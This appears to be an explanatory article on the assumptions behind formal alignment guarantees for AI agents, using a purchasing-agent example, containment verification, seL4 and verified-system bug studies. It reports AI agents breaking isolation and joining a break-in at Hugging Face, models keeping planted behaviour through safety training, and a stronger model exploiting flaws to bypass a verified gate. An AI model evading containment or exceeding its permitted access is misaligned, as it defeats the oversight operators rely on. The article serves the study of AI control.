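# Load-bearing assumptions in formal guarantees of alignment for deployed AI systems

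## What does a formal guarantee say, and when does it rest on an assumption?

A formal guarantee is a mathematically proved statement that a property holds whenever a list of assumptions holds. Engineers obtain such guarantees for conventional software, such as encryption libraries. Researchers now seek them for AI systems too, especially agents, in which a trained model chooses actions (paying a bill, changing a database, sending a document) and the software around it carries them out. They hope to guarantee alignment, which in the broad sense means that a system does what people want.

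Every such guarantee is conditional. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, writes the general form as

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⊢ P

where A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions, P is the guaranteed property, ∧ stands for "and", and ⊢ means that the left side proves the right. Someone who accepts the proof has accepted the whole line, which is less than accepting P. To get P as well, they have to vouch for every one of the assumptions.

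### A purchasing agent with a daily limit

Suppose a small firm lets an AI agent spend up to 1,000 pounds a day on supplies. A learned model (the trained AI, here a language model) reads the stock list, picks suppliers and requests payments. Each request goes to a gate, a short conventional program that looks up the day's spending in a ledger and releases the payment only if the ledger total plus the new amount is at most 1,000 pounds. The system consists of the learned model, the gate, the ledger and the bank connection.

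A proof applies to a mathematical description of the bank and the computer, called the environment model, and not to the real ones. In this model, payments happen one after another, and each one raises the ledger by its amount before the next arrives. The specification is the precise statement of the property to prove, here that T, the total that leaves the account in a calendar day, never exceeds 1,000. A proof checker, such as the kernel of the proof language Lean, checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. The firm may also run a runtime monitor, a program that checks stated conditions while the agent works. For example, it might compare the ledger with the bank's records every few minutes and halt payments if they disagree.

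The firm relies on four assumptions:

- every payment passes the gate;
- the ledger is current, meaning that at the moment a payment leaves, the ledger total equals T;
- the gate runs as proved, so that the program on the firm's server behaves like the one in the proof;
- the limit expresses what the owner wanted.

The proof is by induction on the day's payments. At midnight T is 0, which is within the limit. Suppose T is within the limit just before a payment of *a* pounds leaves the account. Every payment passes through the gate, and the gate runs as proved, so it released this one only because the ledger total plus *a* was at most 1,000. The ledger is current, so its total was T. The new total, T + *a*, is therefore at most 1,000. Hence T stays within the limit after every payment of the day. The proof makes no assumptions about the learned model, which may request any payment.

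Real spending caps depend on similar lists of conditions. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, built a cap on what an agent may spend on calls to a paid language model, and listed the conditions it needs. The estimate that the program reserves before each call must never be too low. The provider must respect the limit on reply length and report its charges truthfully. The reply-length condition fails for reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit does not cover, so Khan excludes those models from the formal claim.

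### Valid, satisfiable, applicable

Validity is whether P follows from the assumptions, and a proof checker can settle it. Satisfiability is whether the assumptions can all be true together, and one way to show that they can is to describe a situation, real or imaginary, in which they all hold. Applicability is whether the assumptions are true of the system actually running. For the purchasing agent, checking this means finding out about a server, a bank and the people who maintain the ledger.

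Satisfiability matters because contradictory assumptions prove anything. Suppose the firm's list includes the rule "the ledger records each payment the moment it leaves" and, from an older document, "the ledger records the day's payments at six in the evening". A payment leaves at ten in the morning. Let Q be the statement that the ledger contains this payment at noon. The first rule implies Q, and the second implies not-Q. Q implies "Q or P" for any statement P, since an "or" statement needs only one true side. Not-Q rules out Q, which leaves P. P could be the 1,000-pound limit, but it could equally be a one-pound limit or the statement that the agent spent a million pounds that morning. A proof checker would accept all these proofs because they are valid, but they are vacuous. They hold only because nothing could satisfy their assumptions, so they rule out no behaviour.

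Contradictions in working code are harder to spot. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) give a small example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A search function is specified to return a position strictly between a start and an end, and it is called to search between 0 and 1. No whole number lies between them, so the function can't meet its specification, and Dafny uses that specification to prove that a list containing only 42 and 43 also contains 45. Tomb and Joshi then checked four bodies of Dafny code for proofs that succeed without using the statement to be proved, which is a sign of contradictory assumptions. In one of them, they got 69 warnings from an inconsistency in the background axioms that Dafny adds to every program, which its developers have since fixed.

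With AI agents, the conflict may be between two policies that each sound reasonable. In Gopinath's example, one policy guarantees that an operator can always revoke an agent's authority, while an interface rule lets the agent remove every way of revoking it. Whether the two strictly contradict each other depends on their exact wording and timing, which is a reason to write them formally.

Assumptions can be consistent and still be false of the firm in question. An imaginary firm with a flawless ledger is enough to show that the purchasing agent's list is satisfiable, but the real firm may have a bad ledger. Gopinath points out that when a system changes after deployment and a premise stops being true, the proof of the implication is still valid, but applying it to the system is no longer justified. An engineer who responds to a lost guarantee by rechecking the proof may therefore find nothing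 wrong with it.

### Two payments at the same moment

The ledger shows 900 pounds spent so far that day. The agent requests 80 pounds for paper and, in parallel, 70 for toner. The gate checks the paper order, calculates a total of 980 pounds, and approves it. Before the ledger records that payment, the gate checks the toner order, still reads 900, calculates 970, and approves that too. Both payments go through, bringing the day's total to 1,050 pounds.

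The gate behaved as the proof describes both times, but the ledger assumption failed. In the environment model, payments happen one after another. That afternoon they overlapped, so when the toner payment left, the ledger showed 900 but T was already 980.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this failure stale authorization. In their smallest case, a team has spent 9 of its 10 budget credits. Two transfers of 1 credit each pass the check, and the team ends at 11. In a larger test, 256 operations competed for a budget that had room for 50. One of the checkers they tried was Cedar, a widely known engine for authorization policies. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how its developers modelled its decision-making component in Lean and proved properties of it. When Cedar decided from a spending figure attached to each request, about 81 operations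 went through on average. The four variants that protected the budget between the check and the payment let through exactly 50. Proofs about how Cedar reaches a decision from its policies and the supplied facts do not prevent overspending if those facts are out of date.

A separate check can provide no protection if a competing change occurs between the check and the write. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, forced such changes while testing sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, on a real database. They found that 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same rate as with no check. Making the check part of the write itself reduced unsafe writes to zero in 3,520 decisions, but only for hazards the designers had declared. All five additional hazards outside the declared conditions got through. Because the experimenters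 chose the worst moment for the competing change, the 45.5% doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. It does happen, however. Khan's catalogue of budget problems in agent software has 11 entries in which several sub-agents draw on one budget. In a test of that pattern, an unlocked shared counter exceeded its cap in all 30 trials, while a properly locked one never did.

### Load-bearing assumptions

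A guarantee can list an assumption without depending on it. The term "load-bearing", for an assumption that a guarantee does depend on, comes from James Dewar, who developed assumption-based planning at the research institution RAND, originally for the US Army. The method looks for the assumptions on which an existing plan depends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) counted an assumption as "important" if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. For example, the Army's concept for future operations assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective. That assumption was important because the concept was in serious trouble without it. The concept also assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces, but the Army's operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone on some occasion, so this assumption was not important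 by the 1993 definition. Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing".

Dewar distinguishes whether an assumption is load-bearing from whether it is vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. The rest of his method concerns watching the vulnerable assumptions and preparing for their failure. In his example of a dinner for two, the assumption that the guest is free that evening is load-bearing whatever the occasion, but it is vulnerable for a first date and fairly solid for a spouse's birthday. In the purchasing example, both assumptions are load-bearing. The assumption that the gate runs as proved may be quite safe on a well-kept server, but the ledger assumption is vulnerable as soon as the agent can send two requests at once.

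A load-bearing assumption in a formal guarantee is one whose failure would leave the guaranteed property unsupported. The removal test identifies these assumptions by dropping one from the list and checking whether P still follows from the others. Without "every payment passes the gate", the agent might use a company card that bypasses the gate. Without "the ledger is current", the paper and toner orders could both go through. Without "the gate runs as proved", a botched software update might make the gate approve everything. In each case, the remaining assumptions can all be true while the day's total is over 1,000, so P no longer follows from them. P may still be true, since on a day when the agent buys only one box of pens the total stays under the limit however out of date the ledger is, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it.

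Tomb and Joshi automated a version of the test. Their tool uses the solver behind Dafny to identify which facts a proof used, and any assumption not among them can be removed. They found 270 unnecessary assumptions across the four bodies of code. In their example, a search routine requires a sorted list, but Dafny proves only that the search never reads past the list's ends, which is also true for unsorted lists. An unnecessary assumption like this can be a sign that the specification is too weak. The programmer presumably also wanted the search to find items, but the specification didn't require a proof of that.

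The assumptions have to be checked for consistency before the test is applied. If they contradict each other, P can follow from the contradiction alone, so an assumption outside the contradiction can look unnecessary even if P would depend on it once the contradiction was fixed. The test can also miss assumptions that have backups. Suppose the firm's bank independently refuses to pay out more than 1,000 pounds a day. Either the gate or the bank is then enough to guarantee P, so P still follows when any single assumption is removed, and no assumption counts as load-bearing. But P is no longer guaranteed if the ledger lags and the bank's cap also fails. Where there are backups, the test therefore has to cover combinations of assumptions as well as single ones.

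The strength of an assumption also matters. If a gate blocks any payment that would take the ledger total above 900 pounds, the true total stays within 1,000 pounds as long as the ledger is never more than 100 pounds behind. This assumption is weaker than requiring a fully current ledger, but it supports the same guarantee and is easier to keep true.

### The written limit and the owner's wishes

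The removal test shows that the proof does not depend on the fourth assumption, that the limit expresses what the owner wanted. Without it, the day's total still stays within 1,000 pounds. But the assumption is load-bearing for the claim the owner probably cares about, that the agent will not spend more than the owner would have allowed. The limit applies to calendar days, so an agent that pays out 1,000 pounds at five to midnight and another 1,000 at five past has complied with it. Gopinath gives a similar example, checked in Lean. Two agents share a budget of 10, and their supervisor signs only totals of 5 or less. One agent spends 2 and the supervisor signs. The other, which has permission to act alone, then spends 6. The total of 8 is within the budget but more than the supervisor would have signed.

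"Alignment" covers everything from obeying a written limit to doing what people intend even when nobody wrote it down. Most existing proofs concern the written limit. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe an AI travel agent bound by clauses such as a budget of 2,000 euros including fees, and a program that carries out an action only if it comes with a proof that the clauses will still hold. They distinguish this from training an agent to follow human intentions, and acknowledge that enforcement cannot repair an agreement whose terms are wrong. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that the software around an agent enforces a policy on its actions, but they put truthfulness and non-deception outside the theorem's scope. Even written properties are only partly covered. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026)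 reviewed 38 studies, which typically aim to verify a formula over an agent's actions and the states they lead to, and found no system with formally grounded guarantees for a whole task. The firm has written down only one number for its purchasing agent, so proving that the agent buys only what its owner would have wanted would first require a specification of what the owner wants.

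## What can be proved about an agent without trusting the model inside it?

The proof of the purchasing agent's spending limit required no assumptions about the learned model. Moon and Varshney generalize this into a method they call containment verification. They leave the model unverified and aim to prove that the agentic framework follows a policy whatever the model outputs. The framework is the conventional software that turns those outputs into file reads, tool calls or payments.

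Most other safety methods depend on how the model behaves, which nobody can currently verify formally. Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which models kept deliberately planted behaviour through standard safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not faithfully describe how it reached its answer. A framework, however, is an ordinary program that engineers can specify and verify. They compare it to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails.

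### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

In Dafny, a programmer can declare a method without writing its body. The verifier can then rely only on the type of value the method returns, so a proof must hold for every value of that type. Verification researchers call this "havoc". Moon and Varshney declare the learned model this way, as a method that returns a value of type Action. Each Action is a request the framework accepts, with its arguments, such as "pay 80 pounds to supplier 12". The type belongs to the framework's interface and stays the same when someone swaps the model.

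The proof therefore holds whether the model is highly capable, faulty or controlled by instructions hidden in a web page, since in each case the model only produces some sequence of actions. Testing covers only the inputs that the testers tried, and a statistical guarantee covers only inputs drawn from a stated distribution. But because the proof can't rely on the model to behave well, the framework has to block any action that would break the policy.

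### The theorem

The theorem treats a system as a machine in which an action *a*, taken in state *s*, produces an event *e* and a new state *s′*. The event is whatever crosses the boundary between the framework and the outside world, such as a payment leaving the account. If the framework rejects the action, the event is "no effect". Every action must lead to an event and a next state, so the machine can't count as safe just because it has no steps to take. A policy Π(*s, a, e, s′*) defines which steps are acceptable.

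There are two such machines. The design, D, briefly describes how the framework should behave, and the implementation, I, describes in detail what the software does. Both accept the same actions, but each has its own policy, Π_D and Π_I respectively. The theorem has two premises.

1. The design is safe for every action sequence. Whatever actions *a₀, a₁, a₂, …* arrive, every step the design takes satisfies Π_D.
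2. The implementation refines the design. This means that there is a relation R between the states of the two machines, and a relation Q between their events, with three properties:
   - R relates the two starting states.
   - Suppose R relates *d* to *s*, and the implementation can move from *s* to *s′* on action *a* with event *e*. Then the design can move from *d* to some *d′* on the same action with some event *f*, where R relates *d′* to *s′* and Q relates *f* to *e*.
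   - If the design's step satisfies Π_D, the matching step of the implementation satisfies Π_I.

The conclusion is that, whatever chooses the actions, every run of the implementation satisfies

Π_I(*sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁*) for every *i* ≥ 0.

For the purchasing agent on a single day, the design's state could be one number, T, the total spent so far. A request for *a* pounds raises T by *a* if the result is at most 1,000, and otherwise has no effect. The implementation's state is a list of ledger rows, and R relates T to any list of rows that adds up to T. Suppose the rows are 500 and 400, and the model requests 80 pounds. The program adds the rows, checks that the payment would keep the total within 1,000, sends the payment and writes a third row. The matching step of the design raises T from 900 to 980, and the rows still add up to T.

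Checking refinement exposes coding mistakes. If the code dropped the pence before writing each row, a payment of 80.90 pounds would leave the rows at 980 and T at 980.90. R would no longer relate the two states, so Dafny would reject the proof.

The theorem follows by induction. For any run of the implementation, the first property of refinement relates its starting state to the design's. If after *i* steps the implementation is in a state *sᵢ* related to a design state *dᵢ*, then by the second property its next step, to *sᵢ₊₁*, has a matching design step on the same action, to a state *dᵢ₊₁* related to *sᵢ₊₁*. Repeating this argument builds a run of the design driven by the actions that the model chose. Premise 1 covers all action sequences, including this one, so each step of the design's run satisfies Π_D. The third property then gives Π_I for each step of the implementation.

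The mathematics here is fairly simple. The hard part is proving the two premises for a particular framework, and Dafny checks the proofs of both.

### From modelled events to real effects

So far the theorem is about events in a mathematical machine, but the firm cares about money leaving its bank. Moon and Varshney connect the two with a corollary. If every externally visible effect of the running system is represented by some event of I, then every such effect satisfies Π_I. This requires that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface, an assumption they call effect exclusivity.

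In the purchasing example, effect exclusivity is the assumption that every payment passes through the gate. If the agent can also pay by company card, the theorem is still true, but the corollary no longer applies because no event of I represents the card payments.

This requirement, which security engineers call complete mediation, is much older than language models. It is one of Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a protected resource. The monitor must always run, it must be protected from modification by anything it governs, and it must be small enough to verify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies these criteria to agents and finds that rules written into the model's input, such as "please stay in this directory", fail all three. A check outside the model can meet all three, but only for the path it covers.

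Other recent proofs about agents also depend on complete mediation. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a program that checks tool calls against policies written in Lean, and proves that any call the program allows satisfies the policy. A claim about what the agent can do also assumes that every consequential tool call goes through the check and that the facts the check uses match the real environment. The second assumption failed for the firm's ledger.

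*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) relies on seven assumptions about the deployment for its machine-checked theorems, which cover attacks that hide instructions in text the model reads. One assumption is complete mediation, which an agent with an unmonitored browser violates. Another is that starting a new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content, which fails if a memory feature carries text from one session to the next. Some of the assumptions are easy to meet by construction. For example, the test harness of AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, provides complete mediation because it checks and executes every call itself, so the model has no other way to reach a tool.

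The guarantees also need an assumption about overlapping actions. Moon and Varshney's implementation machine leaves out concurrency, so the two simultaneous orders that took the firm to 1,050 pounds are not a run of I. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* requires the monitor to decide one request at a time, so software that issues calls in parallel must first put them in some order.

### The trusted base

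A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. For a deployed system, Moon and Varshney list:

- the policy Π_I;
- the relations R and Q;
- effect exclusivity;
- the code that converts the model's raw output into a value of type Action and hands it to the verified program;
- Dafny's verifier, and the compiler that translates the verified source into Python.

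The learned model, its prompts and its training are not on the list. R and Q are arguably there out of caution. The theorem's conclusion doesn't mention them, so a badly chosen relation should make the proof fail rather than let a false conclusion through. The conversion code also needs less trust than one might expect. If it misreads a request for 80 pounds as one for 800, the gate checks the 800, and the daily limit still holds. The firm may still end up with far too much paper, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

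Other projects define the trusted base differently. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent harness written in Lean whose trusted base includes Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, several standard programs such as git, and the model provider's interface. Moon and Varshney also mention the operating system and hardware, but place them outside the theorem, so a shorter list of trusted components doesn't necessarily mean that a system depends on less. The guarantees in *L3M* apply to individual checks. It argues informally, but does not prove, that the checks together make the whole system safe.

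According to Moon and Varshney, a deployed system can break its intended policy in three ways: the refinement may not hold, some effect may bypass the interface, or Π_I may fail to capture what people meant. Dafny reports only the first kind of failure.

### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program is a graph in which each node does a piece of work, such as calling a language model, and outputs a label. The framework then follows the edge with that label to the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar loop, so PocketFlow is a reasonable small-scale model of them.

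The verified interface has four kinds of action, and the policy sets three limits. The agent may read only files in a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. In the Dafny proof, these become statements about what the framework has recorded at every point in a run:

- each recorded file path starts with the name of the workspace folder;
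- each recorded tool call is in the set of allowed tools;
- the step count is at most the maximum.

The first statement can be true even when the limit it stands for is broken. Suppose the workspace is /work and the check only compares characters. The path /work/../payroll passes because it starts with /work, but on most systems ".." means "go up one folder", so the path leads to /payroll. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on whether other code resolves the path before the check.

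Moon and Varshney ran the method on two example agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny accepted all the final proofs, although in one specification a limit held only vacuously. Checking took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a program. They also tested the compiled Python version on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events, but this test doesn't guarantee the same for inputs they didn't try.

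The interface is very small, with only four kinds of action. A framework with dozens would need correspondingly more proof cases, and Moon and Varshney leave LangChain to future work.

### What a boundary can enforce

Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if it is a condition on the action, its arguments, the resulting event and the state of the system. This covers much of what people fear from agents. An agent has to act on something outside itself to copy a model's weights to an unapproved server, delete files, make an irreversible payment or switch off monitoring, and a policy can refer to that action.

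The framework cannot always check whether an agent's statements are true. Suppose the purchasing agent can also email staff, and it writes, "The toner arrives on Tuesday." The framework receives the recipient and the text, so it can check that the recipient works for the firm and that the text is under 500 characters. But whether the sentence is true depends on the delivery date the supplier promised. Unless that date is part of the system's state, the framework has the same information whether the message is true or false, so any policy must either allow it in both cases or block it in both.

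A claim in a fixed format is easier to check. If the message had a separate field for the delivery date, the policy could require that date to match the supplier's confirmation, which would be an ordinary boundary property. This would guarantee only that the two dates match, and the confirmation might be wrong. Free text is harder to check because the same falsehood can be worded in countless ways. Non-manipulation is harder still, because it depends on how a message affects its reader, and someone can manipulate a reader using only true sentences.

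An engineer could have a second learned model judge each message and write a policy that requires its approval. The theorem would then guarantee that the agent sends only messages the second model approved. This may be useful, but it is much weaker than a guarantee that the messages are true. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of runtime guardrails, lists fallible judgements of this kind as one of four ways in which agents fit poorly with the standard theory of execution monitors.

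In that theory, execution monitors enforce safety properties, meaning that something bad never happens, but they can't make something good happen. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent for security analysts that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Havoc makes this impossible to prove, because the arbitrary action sequences include ones in which the model never acts on a ticket. *CaMeLoT* gets further by checking whole plans instead of only single actions. The agent's learned model writes its plan as a short program, and a model checker examines the possible paths through it before any of it runs. If some path leaves a ticket open, the checker returns that path and the learned model has to repair the plan.

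### CaMeL, VeriGuard and AgentSpec

Three systems from 2025 also check an agent's actions with software outside the model, but they differ in how much anyone has proved about them. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two language models. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, one sees the user's request and writes the plan, while the other reads untrusted text such as emails and has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and applies a policy to every tool call. CaMeL came without formal verification, and it assumes that the user's prompt and the outputs of some tools are trustworthy. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a plain-English request into a policy program and a set of formal conditions, and a verifier proves that the program meets the conditions. This approach assumes that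 the conditions express what the user meant, and that a language model correctly extracts the program's inputs while the agent runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a rule language in which a user can require, for example, that the agent ask before sending money to anyone outside the family. The paper gives the language a precise meaning but tests its enforcement without proving it correct. AgentSpec assumes that the rules, and the points at which the software checks them, cover everything dangerous, and some rules leave the decision to a user or a language model.

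VeriGuard still requires trust in the model that extracts the values its policy program checks. If the purchasing agent orders 800 pounds' worth of paper but the extracting model reports 80, the policy program correctly approves 80 pounds and the agent spends 800. This particular mismatch can't occur in containment verification, because the framework acts on the same value it checks.

VeriGuard still did well in tests. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, it reduced the average attack success rate from 51.9% to zero. It's hard to say how much the proof contributed, because when Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, the rate reached zero before they added formal verification. A simple guardrail that asked a language model to judge each action also reduced the rate to zero, though the agent completed fewer of its tasks.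 The system's response to a violation made a clear difference. When it only told the agent about the violation and let it make a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded, even with a verified policy.

### More capable models

According to the abstract for a seminar on Moon and Varshney's work, the proof applies equally to narrow, general and superintelligent systems, including adversarial ones. This is correct for the modelled interface, because the theorem covers every sequence of actions that a more capable model could choose. No series of requests takes the implementation machine over 1,000 pounds, so better planning cannot find one.

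Effect exclusivity is less secure. Suppose the firm's server has an undiscovered flaw that would let a program reach the bank without passing the gate. Strictly speaking, effect exclusivity is then already false, however capable the model is. Moon and Varshney reason similarly that the remaining check is whether the running software matches its formal description, which does not depend on the model. But a weak model will probably never find the flaw, so the limit will hold in practice, though partly by luck. A stronger model might find and use it. The firm can therefore keep the proof when it upgrades its model, but a year without incidents under the old model is poor evidence that the isolation will hold under the new one.

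Isolation has already failed in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated in July 2026. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. No formal proof was at stake, but the incident is evidence that an assumption of isolation can be false even when a leading developer intends to keep agents apart.

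A model's capability also matters for actions the policy allows. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorization system whose core, verified in Lean, checks that a required approval exists and then uses it up. The proof does not cover whether the reviewer was right to approve. A model that writes more persuasive requests could collect more approvals without breaking any rule the system enforces, so manipulation becomes a problem again.

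Moon and Varshney advise keeping the interface narrow. A framework that offers only "read the stock list" and "pay an approved supplier" can have a strong guarantee. If it also offers a general command line, the action becomes "run this text", and enforcing the policy requires working out what the text would do. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest how difficult that is. Rules written by a language model stopped 87% of risky programs in their tests, but some rules covered only the sensitive files named in the examples they were based on. An agent that writes software usually has to run it as well, so a narrow interface may not be an option. Its safety then depends mostly on the sandbox around it, which Moon and Varshney recommend in any case, and which engineers typically audit but do not formally verify.

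## What do the proofs assume about machines, surrounding software and proof checkers?

The third assumption in the purchasing agent example was that the gate runs as proved. That requires a compiler to translate the gate's source code correctly, an operating system to start the program and keep other programs out of its memory, and a processor to execute its instructions as the manual describes. The firm also has to trust the program that checked the proof. Engineers verified operating systems and replicated databases long before anyone tried to verify an agent framework, so there is some record of which of these parts fail.

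### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system kernel whose main job is to keep programs apart. By 2009 its developers had a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification says. Their paper *seL4* names four things that the proof assumes to be correct: the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code.

The list has changed since. On some processor families, automatic tools now prove that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so users there no longer have to trust the compiler or linker. seL4's developers have also proved that the specification implies security properties such as confidentiality, though seL4 does not have every proof on every platform. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs still depend on:

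- about 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors), which mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel;
- about 1,200 lines of boot code;
- hardware that behaves as the model predicts, free from tampering and within its operating conditions;
- correct management of the caches, including the TLB, which stores recent address translations;
- a set of conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, which the developers identified by hand and might have left incomplete;
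- devices with direct memory access (DMA) being absent or well behaved;
- for confidentiality only, a hardware model that includes every channel through which information can leak.

The DMA assumption matters for isolation. Suppose the firm runs the agent's software and the gate as separate programs on seL4. The kernel stops the agent's program from writing to the gate's memory. But a disk controller or network card with DMA writes to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty driver could make the device overwrite the gate or the kernel. The kernel's proof applies to such a machine only if someone also verifies the drivers. If the agent's program can reach the drivers, effect exclusivity also depends on them.

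The developers know that the assumption about leaks is false. A program can sometimes infer a secret from how long another program takes to run, and the hardware model leaves out timing. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but its conclusion covers only the channels in the model. A guarantee that the agent can never learn the payroll would depend on this assumption, but the firm's spending limit doesn't.

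A hardware fault, however, could break the limit directly. In binary, 900 is 1110000100. If a cosmic ray flips the first digit in the ledger's memory, the recorded total drops to 388, and the gate will approve up to 612 pounds more, which could bring the true total to 1,512. Error-correcting memory makes this much rarer, but seL4's developers use cosmic rays as an example of something that neither proofs nor ordinary software tests can rule out.

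They also assume that the underlying logic is consistent and that their proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, checked the proof correctly. They think both are very likely, and advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions first.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for assumptions that had failed. They studied three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and ran the servers with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it. They spent more than eight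 months searching for errors in the protocols the servers use to agree.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, which are hard to get right and a common source of bugs in unverified systems. Eleven were in the shim layer, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

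Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the network, the disk or message size. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from a network connection returns a whole request, but it may return only part of one. Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network but used a transport protocol that can drop or duplicate messages. Another bug affected Verdi servers restarting after a crash. If a temporary problem, such as too many open files, kept a server from opening its saved snapshot of the data, the server behaved as if no snapshot existed and could answer as though nothing had happened before the crash. If the firm kept its ledger on such a server, the gate might read a total of zero at four in the afternoon and approve another 1,000 pounds.

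One of the crashes happened inside code generated from a verified function. After one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory on another server while listing the missing entries. The function was mathematically correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory it would use.

Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. Such a failure is often harmless for a spending limit, since a crashed gate makes no payments. Two of the bugs in the tools were arguably worse, because they could make IronFleet's verification framework pass an incorrect program.

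Fonseca and colleagues conclude that most testing should target the components at the interface, which amount to a few hundred lines. A toolkit that focuses on these components detected 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs. The study is weaker evidence that operating systems, compilers and processors are safe to trust, because bugs in those were outside its scope, and its sample of three prototypes is small.

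*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a similar result from April 2026. An AI agent tested lean-zip, a compression program that other AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, more than 105 million times. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on. It also found a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about. If the firm's gate were written in Lean, it would rely on the same runtime.

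### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

A proof about a compiled program rather than its source code doesn't have to assume that the compiler is correct. Such proofs used to take too much expert time for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's language model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in compiled form. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal-methods company.

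The news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a project that automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications for Claude to prove. The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries. A fuzz test is a small program that repeatedly passes generated inputs to a library to see whether any of them causes a crash. It tries only a sample of inputs, while a proof can cover every input up to some size. The project's proofs came to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq), or about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions.

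The property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the number of tests to which this applies, 239. The guarantee has several conditions, and each leaves something out:

- **The chosen entry points.** A library function that none of the 239 tests reaches has no proof. An application may also call the same functions in a different order or with different settings.
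- **RISC-V binaries.** The proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V processors and linked with musl, a compact version of the standard C library. The same source code compiled for a laptop or an ordinary server produces a different binary.
- **A modelled Linux.** A real kernel might respond to a request in a way that the model excludes.
- **A single thread.** Errors that occur only when two threads use a library at once are outside the theorem, much as the two simultaneous orders were outside the purchasing agent's.
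- **A fixed amount of memory.** The proofs do not establish what happens on a machine that provides a different amount.
- **Inputs under 64 MB.** Some errors in calculating sizes appear only with larger files.

A program can also satisfy the property and still give wrong answers. A library that read invoices, turned 800 pounds into 80 and then exited normally would not violate the theorem. To show that a program gives the right answers, someone has to prove that it meets a fuller specification. Claude did this for the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, proving that the code follows the published standard for that compression format.

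Suppose the purchasing agent uses one of the 123 libraries on an ordinary x86 server. Strictly speaking, the firm has no theorem about the program it runs. The firm may still benefit from fixes to the source code, which help on every platform. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

### The same approach on x86

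A week later, the security company Zellic published a proof for the kind of machine the firm probably has. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a theorem about a 64-bit x86 program linked with glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use. The proof covers the program's execution from when Linux loads it until it exits.

Much of the difficulty comes from glibc itself. Before its own code begins, a plain C program on x86 with glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one on RISC-V with musl. Glibc also chooses between versions of a routine depending on the processor. On the machine Zellic used, glibc's string comparison routine has 316 instructions, compared with 14 in musl's.

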